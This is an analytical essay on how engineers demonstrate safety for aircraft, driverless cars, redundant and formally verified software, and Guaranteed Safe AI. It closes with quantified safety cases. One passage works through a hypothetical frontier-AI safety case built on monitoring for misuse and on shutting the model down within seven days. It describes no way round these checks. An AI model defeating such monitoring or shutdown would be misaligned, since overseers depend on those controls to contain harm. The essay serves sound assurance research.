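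The lack of an independent measure of similarity also makes Downer's own theory hard to test, because it is too easy to call a design change small when the aircraft proves safe and large when it crashes. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi studied Boeing's composite Dreamliner and found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as a radical innovation. If those engineers are right, and composite aircraft are as safe as their predecessors, design stability explains less than Downer claims. He answers that composites already had decades of military use, and that engineers who call such a change radical only show how conservative their industry is. The military experience does support his case.

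### The driverless-car record

A driverless car depends heavily on software that has learned from data, and its makers update that software often. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. According to Strigini (2021), their best-known result is that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to give 95 per cent confidence in a rate of about one death per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Certified Control* (2021) compared it with the 20 million miles that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, claimed at the time.

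By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. Its published rates and reductions imply these counts:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
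| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The Waymo counts come from crash reports that US regulators require, and they include crashes that were another driver's fault. For human drivers, the analysts used police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. They did not adjust the human rates for the other two outcomes, which probably favours the human drivers.

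The comparison still has limits. The analysts lacked the data to adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a car could beat it without being as safe as a careful driver. Some Waymo cars also travel empty between passengers, when nobody inside can be hurt, but that cannot explain an equally large fall in airbag deployments.

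Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and the methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

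The evidence on injuries is therefore strong. Three serious crashes is a small count, but it would be unlikely if the true average were above nine, and even nine would be about 85 per cent below the human figure. The evidence on deaths is weak because human drivers, at one death per 100 million miles, would cause only about 2.7 in the distance Waymo has covered. A car no safer than they are would have a 7 per cent chance of causing none. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and does not report them separately.

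### What an update does to miles already driven

Kalra and Paddock's calculation applies to a car that never changes. *Certified Control* takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the miles driven before it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that the redesign following a fatal crash could make the data obsolete.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too few miles per release for reliable statistics, and that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the service's average safety so far, but it does not establish whether the next release will be safe. Waymo agrees, and it assesses each release before putting it on the road.

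In the spring of 2026 the company's cars drove about 17 million miles a month. If it released new software monthly, each version would cover about that distance, over which human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes, including three or four serious ones, and 0.2 deaths. A month would be ample time to notice a version that injured people as often as human drivers do, but barely enough to make the same comparison for serious injuries and far too little for deaths.

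There is some reassurance in how steady the results have been. An early comparison over 7.1 million miles, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts, found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to the latest 82 per cent. Running totals can hide a recent decline, but the difference between two of them cannot. Waymo's figures to March 2026 also imply three serious crashes, so the next 51 million miles added none, where human drivers would have had about eight. (The latest count may rise, because Waymo leaves a crash unclassified until it obtains the police report.)

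Each good release is another success for Waymo's way of developing and approving software, so the success-run formula can be used to estimate the probability that the next release will be good. After 50 good releases, the estimate would be 51/52, or about 0.98. But Airbus had a much longer record when it released the A320 software that it later had to withdraw.

Statisticians have looked for ways to give partial credit for an earlier version's service record. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) start with an assessor's confidence that an update did not make the vehicle less safe, however safe the old version was. They show that if she is 95 per cent confident of this, a very long failure-free record for the old version can raise her worst-case confidence in the new one to at most 95 per cent. Raising it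 further requires evidence from the new version. Suppose the target is no more than one failure in 1,000 trips, and she assumes that a good version fails once in 10,000. Then 1,000 failure-free trips after the update raise her confidence to about 98 per cent.

The words "however safe the old version was" matter because, under the looser belief that new versions are usually no worse than old ones, a long enough clean record for the old car can reduce confidence in the new one. Such a record shows that the old car was extremely safe, which makes it more plausible that the new one is less safe.

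Old evidence may also support less confidence than it seems to when only the driving conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven through the winter and will next drive in summer. In their example, the assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, yet 1,000 winter traffic situations without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave software changes for later work.

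All these methods need an estimate of the probability that an improvement does harm, which can be hard to judge even when the improvement is real. Littlewood and Strigini give the mechanical example of strengthening one part of a structure, which can shift the strain to another part that cannot bear it. They would trust a series of small improvements only if the interactions between parts stayed simple and well understood.

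In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli looked for a similar effect in a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a separate monitor braked when it detected an imminent collision. The researchers saved the network at several stages of training and ran each version through the same trips. They then replayed each crash with the monitor active to see whether it would have prevented the collision.

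Researchers found that further training could make a self-driving car's network a safer driver but the car as a whole less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network alone would crash 100 times in a given distance and a safety monitor prevents 90 of those crashes, leaving ten. More training cuts the network's crashes to 40, but it mostly removes the easy cases that the monitor used to catch. If the monitor now prevents only 20, the car crashes 20 times, twice as often as before. An assessor therefore cannot measure the monitor once and apply the result to later versions of the network, but has to test the whole car again.

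## What redundancy, reliability models and proofs can show

Testing a whole system again after every change is expensive, and it cannot confirm the lowest failure rates. Engineers therefore test the parts, which can be allowed to fail far more often than the whole, and calculate the system's failure rate from how they fit together. For some software, they can also prove mathematically that it lacks a certain kind of fault. Both methods can support much stronger claims than testing alone, but only if the engineers have described the system and its surroundings correctly.

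### Test the parts, then multiply

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann was working out how to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority result. Downer (2009) recounts in *When Failure is an Option* that engineers soon realised such redundancy also helped them demonstrate reliability.

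Suppose that a reactor has two emergency shutdown channels, either of which can do the job alone. Engineers can show by testing that each fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, which takes about 30,000 demands without a failure for 95 per cent confidence. They then multiply:

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or one failure of both channels in 100 million demands. Confirming that figure by testing the pair would take about 300 million demands.

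Multiplying two channels' failure probabilities gives the probability that both fail only if the channels fail independently, meaning that a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more likely. If each channel fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, and one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both, they fail together on 0.05 × 0.0001 of demands, or 5 in a million. That is 500 times the 1 in 100 million obtained by assuming independence.

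Engineers call this common-cause failure. Adding a third channel would cut the probability of all the channels failing independently to one in a trillion, but if the shared cause also affects that channel, the total stays at 5 in a million. For shared causes to add no more than one in 100 million, they could account for at most one in 10,000 of a channel's failures. Testers who have seen a channel fail only a few times, or never, cannot know whether the share is that small.

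Some common causes of failure come from outside the system. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. They restarted once the aircraft descended out of the ash. Downer writes that the industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems that moved its controls. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out most of a nuclear plant's backup power.

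Engineers can reduce such risks by separating the channels. Butler and Finelli, the NASA engineers who calculated how long testing would take, accept that electronic units with separate housings and power supplies may wear out more or less independently. Separation doesn't protect against a design fault, because every copy has the same fault. The Ariane 5 rocket had two guidance computers running the same software. On its first flight, in 1996, a number grew too large for the software to handle, and both computers shut down within milliseconds of each other.

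Redundancy also adds parts, because a device has to detect that one channel has failed and switch to the other. If engineers duplicate that device too, they need another to manage the duplicates. Downer quotes a 1993 report to the FAA which concluded that some of these core mechanisms "just have to work correctly". A backup can also fail while idle. In 1995 the FAA criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because its reserve part could break without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster.

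Reliability models of large systems apply the same arithmetic to hundreds of parts. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers often derive these models directly from the design. A model of a program, for example, may include only the sequences of steps its designer planned, and so leave out the designer's mistakes.

### Programs written separately

If identical copies share their faults, engineers can have separate teams write different programs for the same job. This is called N-version programming. Airbus used a form of it in the A310, whose flaps and slats had two programs checking each other.

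Redundancy can greatly improve reliability. Butler and Finelli consider a system that runs three programs once a second and takes a majority vote. Each program fails on one run in a million. If the programs fail independently, the system's chance of failing in any hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 programs for part of an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the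 answers with those of a program they had already tested on several million.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst gave a correct answer more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, there would have been about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

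Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds numbers. More than one overlooked one of the two ways that three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been used in an earlier experiment.

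Their counts also let us calculate how much voting would have helped. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while three programs chosen at random would have had at least two wrong answers on about 37 in a million. Voting would therefore have made the system about 19 times more reliable. That gain is worth having, but an engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently, and so multiplied their failure rates, would have expected a gain of over 600 times.

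The Knight and Leveson experiment used one small problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer among them made several of the same mistakes as others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli report that experiments by other researchers confirmed the main result.

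### Why separate programs fail together

Programs can fail together because of shared mistakes, but also because some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so other programs are more likely to fail on it too. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, building on work by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, showed that this can happen even if the programmers have no influence on each other.

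Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program would fail on input x. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average of θ, written E[θ]. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. Multiplying the two failure rates gives only (E[θ])². That is correct when every input is equally hard, and too low otherwise.

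Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that two programs each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a hard input and never fail on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 10,000. Both fail on one input in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), which is 100 times the one in 100 million given by multiplying their overall failure rates.

Littlewood and Miller also found that if two teams work in such different ways that the inputs hard for one are easy for the other, their programs could fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. But an assessor would need evidence that this had happened, and Littlewood and Strigini see no easy way to get it. Measuring joint failures directly means testing the whole system for as long as before. Relying on earlier projects brings back the problem of a short run of successes.

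A long test without a joint failure does not show independence either. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, there would be about three joint failures in ten billion hours. If the true rate were instead one in ten million hours, a hundred-year test would still have a 92 per cent chance of finding no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would understate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 300. Experiments can therefore refute independence for fairly unreliable programs, but cannot confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

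Cost was the main obstacle to writing a program several times until large language models (LLMs) largely removed it. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with many AI-written implementations of one specification. Programs from the same model may well have more in common than programs by 27 students, so measuring how often they fail together matters even more.

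### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Testers can try only some of a program's inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. To produce one, engineers write a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the program should do. They describe the program in the same mathematical language and then show, step by step, that the specification follows from the description. A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq checks that every step is logically valid.

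A recent example is lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data of less than a gigabyte gives back the original, which testing could check for only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini saw two weaknesses in proofs in 1993. People and their tools make errors in proofs, and an assessor who learns that a proof is wrong can't tell whether the failure rate is very high or very low. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly, and that has happened. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains why AI can now write proofs without anyone having to trust the AI. The program that checks the proofs is small and itself verified, so it rejects any nonsense an AI writes, and the AI has to try again.

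A proof still depends on formal descriptions of the product and its environment, and either may be wrong. A bridge's extra strength can make up for such errors, but software has no general equivalent.

A system can be unsafe despite a correct proof about its software, either because the specification is wrong or because the hardware does not behave as the proof assumes. A proof that the 737 MAX's MCAS function met its specification would have been correct but would not have protected passengers, because the specified behavior was unsafe. A proof about a flight-control program normally assumes that the computer's memory keeps whatever the program stores there, but Airbus warned in 2025 that solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data.

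### Where the bugs in verified software turn up

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing would not know that anyone had verified the program. The agent then bombarded it with malformed files for about 19 hours, in more than 105 million runs.

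The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software on which every compiled Lean program depends. That error affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The agent also found that a 156-byte file falsely labelled as containing an enormous amount of data could crash lean-zip. This bug was in the unverified code that reads the file's header.

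Earlier studies found the same pattern. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, and it has a machine-checked proof. kirancodes recalls that in 2011 Yang and colleagues found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which spread their work over several computers. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the code connecting the verified parts to the network and the operating system, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools.

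This is good evidence that proofs work where engineers apply them. It also means that an assessor who is told a system is "formally verified" still needs a list of the parts and properties that the proofs cover. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, examined such a claim about SP1, a system for proving that a computation was done correctly. The announcement used the word "correctness", but the foundation found it more accurate to say that the developers had verified soundness, a narrower property, for certain instructions. Their proofs also depended on several assumptions, including that they had correctly translated the processor's official specification into Lean.

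### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, verifying even a modest program could take experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic worked with a company called Theorem and used its own model, Claude, to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

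Fuzz tests feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), researchers took 239 existing fuzz-test programs and proved that each will finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

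OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. No human could review proofs on this scale, so confidence in them depends on the proof checker and on the much shorter statements of what Claude proved.

Because the proofs apply to the compiled instructions, nobody has to trust the compiler. But the proofs still rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof for a complete x86 program.

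These are major advances since 1993, when Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems but that no such problems yet existed. Still, a program that never crashes can give wrong answers. A library that calculates drug doses could satisfy all of these proofs and still recommend ten times the right dose. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults like this, which break the unwritten rules for how software should work and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

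To exclude them, someone has to write the rules down. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, specifications and models have become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the examples above support their argument. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by it.

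### A simple channel that may have no faults

A large system may need only a small verified part. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains an argument that Bev Littlewood and John Rushby developed for systems with two very different channels. Channel A does the normal work and is as complex as that work requires, so nobody would believe it has no faults. Channel B is very simple, and its main job is to bring the system to a safe state if A fails dangerously.

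Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would be unsafe, because the inputs that are hard for A may be hard for B as well. Littlewood and Rushby instead use the probability that B has any fault at all. If B has none, the two channels can never fail together. If it has one, they assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The chance that both fail on a random demand is then at most

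p_A × p_B,

where p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect. This multiplication is valid because a hard input can make A more likely to fail, but cannot make B more likely to contain a fault. B either had one already or did not.

An assessor has to estimate both numbers, and one misunderstanding could make both estimates too low. If the engineers misread what the plant needs, for example, they may build the same mistake into A and B. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for such common causes and assume that the whole system fails if one is present. The assessor's probability of failure on the next demand becomes

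C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are her estimates. In the chapter's example, testing supports a P_A of one in 1,000, and analysis of B supports a P_B of one in 1,000. C is one in 100,000, the lowest figure that British nuclear assessors will accept for common-cause faults. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000.

A P_B of one in 1,000 means being 99.9 per cent sure that B is perfect. According to the chapter, this is achievable even after allowing for mistakes in the formal specification and the proof tools. That looks optimistic, since by the success-run formula an assessor would need to see 998 similar programs in a row without a fault. But the result does not depend very much on this figure. If she is only 99 per cent sure, the total rises to 2 in 100,000, and at 90 per cent it is about 1.1 in 10,000, which is still nine times better than A alone.

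In the original example, C accounts for about nine-tenths of the total, and it comes from a regulator's convention rather than a measurement. More testing of A or better proofs about B would hardly improve the result.

The argument also works only if the system has a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever two separately written programs disagreed. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, and a driverless car may need a backup too complex for anyone to believe it is perfect. But where a simple backup is possible, proofs that take little effort make this approach much more practical, because engineers can now hope to verify a program as simple as B completely.

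### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from ordinary software to the behaviour of AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others, describes a family of approaches with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system and its surroundings affect each other. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally this guarantee is a formal proof covering all inputs, but it can also be probabilistic.

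If an AI system controlled an insulin pump, for example, the world model would describe how food, exercise and insulin change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require blood sugar to stay above a safe minimum. Before each dose, the verifier would check that the dose keeps blood sugar above that minimum for every response the world model allows. Engineers could retrain the AI system without understanding the rules it had learned, because the verifier would still block any dose that failed the check.

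Under the proposal, the world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. For the pump, the model could include stronger reactions to insulin than any patient has ever had. The guarantee holds if the patient's true response falls within the range the model covers.

How this would work is much less clear for an AI system that writes software, advises governments or runs a laboratory. Its effects pass through other people, markets and computers, and no existing theory predicts these effects as well as physiology predicts blood sugar. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, acknowledges that such world models "remain challenging to construct".

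One response is to have AI systems learn the models from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that people can analyse formally. It cites research showing that a system can learn a model with measurable error, and that a system can use what it has learned about its surroundings to improve its behaviour with a guarantee of safety. These results make the proposal more plausible for well-defined tasks.

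In open-ended settings, an error measured on past data may not apply to new situations, because the tests may not have represented them. Yu's (2026) review of the field, *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through the observations, the memory or the way the system evaluates its plans, and can persist when it updates itself. A capable planner may make matters worse, since searching through many plans can favour those that the model wrongly predicts are safe.

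The specification may be even harder to write. "Blood sugar stays above this level" is easy to express as mathematics, but "nobody comes to serious harm" is not, because harm can happen in many ways and people disagree about some of them. AI can help draft a specification, but someone still has to judge whether it rules out the right things, which a proof checker cannot do.

More limited guarantees avoid much of this difficulty. The *Singapore Consensus* suggests applying them to parts of a system, or extracting some of what an AI system has learned and rewriting it as verified code. It compares such a system to a physicist who could program a method she had discovered for steering a rocket, but not the method she uses to recognise her mother.

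## Combining the evidence in a safety case and allowing for mistakes in it

The makers of a railway signalling system may have test results, a service record, a reliability model and a proof about part of the software. None of these alone establishes that the system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that combines them, and a regulator or manager reads it before deciding whether the system may operate.

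*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, when Britain introduced them for its nuclear industry. The idea spread after a British committee concluded in the 1970s that detailed rules were not keeping workplaces safe. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), the committee reasoned that firms followed the rules without thinking and that many rules were out of date by the time they took effect. A safety case instead makes the operator responsible for finding the hazards, choosing the controls and explaining why they are adequate.

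Britain later required safety cases for offshore oil and gas, railways and military equipment. Carmakers use them too, as do the makers of some medical devices in the United States. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

### One branch of a safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through part of an imaginary safety case for an AI model that criminals might use for cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One part of the argument, about new types of attack, combines two claims. The first is that the developer can take the model offline within seven days. The second is that a new type of attack would do less than $1 billion of damage in that time, because no earlier one has done that much.

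The seven-day claim depends on three sub-claims:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection.
- Staff take the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

These periods add up to seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. The safety case records this condition as a "side-claim" so that reviewers can question it. The lowest level of the argument is evidence. The evidence for the last sub-claim is a successful test of the shutdown procedure, with a side-claim that the test resembled a real emergency.

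Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as an attack that went unnoticed for three days. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as incomplete test records. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if accurate, doesn't support the claim. For example, a successful drill may be a poor guide to an emergency if there are signs that staff would ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure.

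The developer can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it openly as a remaining doubt. Until then, the affected claim is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it.

### How small doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues gave each piece of evidence and each side-claim an illustrative probability. The resulting confidence in the three sub-claims is 0.48 for detection, 0.81 for revision and 0.56 for shutdown. The seven-day claim needs all three to be true, so they multiplied:

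0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.22.

They also used a more cautious rule that adds up the doubts. The doubts here are 0.52, 0.19 and 0.44, which total more than 1, so the rule does not guarantee any confidence.

The result was low because the inputs were low. This fragment contains seven probabilities, three for evidence and four for side-claims. Barrett and colleagues found that each of the seven would have to be about 99.3 per cent to give 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim.

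A full safety case is much larger. If it had a hundred independent parts and the assessor were 99 per cent sure of each, she would be only 37 per cent sure that all of them were right. To be 95 per cent sure overall, she would need to be 99.95 per cent sure of each part. It is hard to imagine what evidence could justify that much confidence in a claim about how staff will behave in an emergency.

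Barrett and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether any practical method can provide the very high confidence needed when the possible harms are most serious. They expect the problem to be worse for a whole safety case than for their fragment, though they note that several different arguments for the same claim might help.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the inputs less arbitrary. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. They used large language models in place of the experts so that outsiders could repeat the exercise. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

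Multiplication also gives a more thorough case a lower score, because every extra claim adds some doubt. A developer could therefore raise the score by leaving out an awkward side-claim.

### Assurance 2.0

Barrett and colleagues took their rules from Assurance 2.0, a method designed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), confidence depends on how many potential defeaters the assessors have dealt with and how serious they were. Assessors first check that each claim follows logically from the claims below it and that the evidence is strong enough to accept. They then search for defeaters and decide whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept. They give a number only to a case that passes these checks. The aim is a case so well supported that no credible new information would change the decision.

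An assessor has to judge the strength of evidence by how much it changed her confidence, since high confidence after a test may come mostly from what she believed before it.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts as general rules. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, say that the right calculation depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. Their example has three, with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

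| How the sub-claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their doubts may be linked | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each covers a different third of the risk | Take the average | 0.85 |
| All remove the same doubts | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Each gives independent support to the main claim | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

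The remaining doubt is 150 times larger in the top row than in the bottom row, although the three inputs are the same. So an assessor's judgement about how the sub-claims are related can matter far more than the numbers she assigns to them.

The seven-day claim is no better supported under the new method, which also gives 0.22. Detection, revision and shutdown happen one after another and all must succeed, so Bloomfield and Rushby find that multiplication is exactly right in this case.

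If the three sub-claims cover different hazards, the average is the chance that the system copes with the next hazard it meets. But people who call a system safe usually mean that it would cope with all three hazards, and the chance of that could be as low as 0.55.

### Whether the calculations can be trusted

Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, examined 12 techniques for calculating confidence in a safety case. They repeated the inventors' examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed sensible. They found counterexamples to nine of the techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example to repeat.

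In one counterexample that Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the argument for safety depends on having a complete list of hazards. When confidence in the list falls from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, confidence in safety falls only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. Averaging confidence across sub-claims creates another problem. Two sub-claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but splitting the stronger one into ten, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent.

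Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these examples do not undermine their own method. They say assessors would reject an argument with a hopeless hazard list before calculating anything. They also call the splitting example contrived, because smaller pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence.

The first reply is convincing, but Bloomfield and Rushby's own method can give less confidence from two pieces of evidence than from one. In one of their examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. The assessor is only 90 per cent sure that they are independent, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 0.9 and get about 89.6 per cent, which is less than testing gave alone. This can't be right if independence is the only thing in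 doubt, because the tests would still justify 95 per cent even if the analysis added nothing.

Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint was that hardly anyone had checked whether such numbers predict anything. Most inventors of these techniques offered one example with a plausible answer. The best evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone used them to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby answer with reasoning and worked examples, which do not meet that demand.

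Practitioners are sceptical of numerical methods too. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed them negatively and one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves mainly recommend using the numbers to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. That seems sensible, because an assessor can learn which doubt matters most without trusting the overall figure.

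### When the argument itself is wrong

All these calculations deal with doubts that somebody has noticed. An argument can also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the figure assumes that the expert's argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the overall probability is

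P(harm) = P(harm given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(harm given a flawed argument) × P(flawed).

Suppose that there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, and a 1 per cent chance of harm if there is one. Then

P(harm) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the expert's figure. As in the earlier example of a missed design fault, almost all of it comes from the doubt.

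A 1 per cent chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws because many flawed papers are never retracted. Biomedical papers are an imperfect guide to engineering, and Ord and colleagues accept that error rates differ between fields.

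They look for flaws in the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations. The argument is sound only if all three are adequate. For calculations, they suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake in each simple step, partly because hospitals get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them. At that rate, an analysis with 20 steps has about a 2 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake, though many mistakes would be harmless.

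It is harder to estimate how likely harm is if the argument is flawed. People often give bad arguments for true conclusions, so a flaw does not make an accident certain. An assessor could start from the accident rate of earlier airliners when judging a new one, but she has no such rate for a design unlike any before it.

If an assessor assumes the worst, that a flaw always leads to failure, she gets the conservative bound that Bishop and colleagues derived, which is never smaller than her doubt. Engineers who are 99 per cent sure that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 therefore can't safely treat a rate below one in 1,000 as certain, as some do, because their 1 per cent of doubt puts the bound at one in 100 or higher.

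When an expert calculates a tiny risk, almost any other value is higher, because there is hardly any room below it. This weakens the objection to the formula that a flaw might just as well mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, though Ord and colleagues agree that this can happen in general.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, which would make the problem hopeless. Their answer is to find a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the chance of harm is 1 per cent when both are flawed, flaws add only one in a million to the risk. But as with redundant channels, shared flaws reduce the gain, and two arguments written by the same team from the same list of hazards could easily share many.

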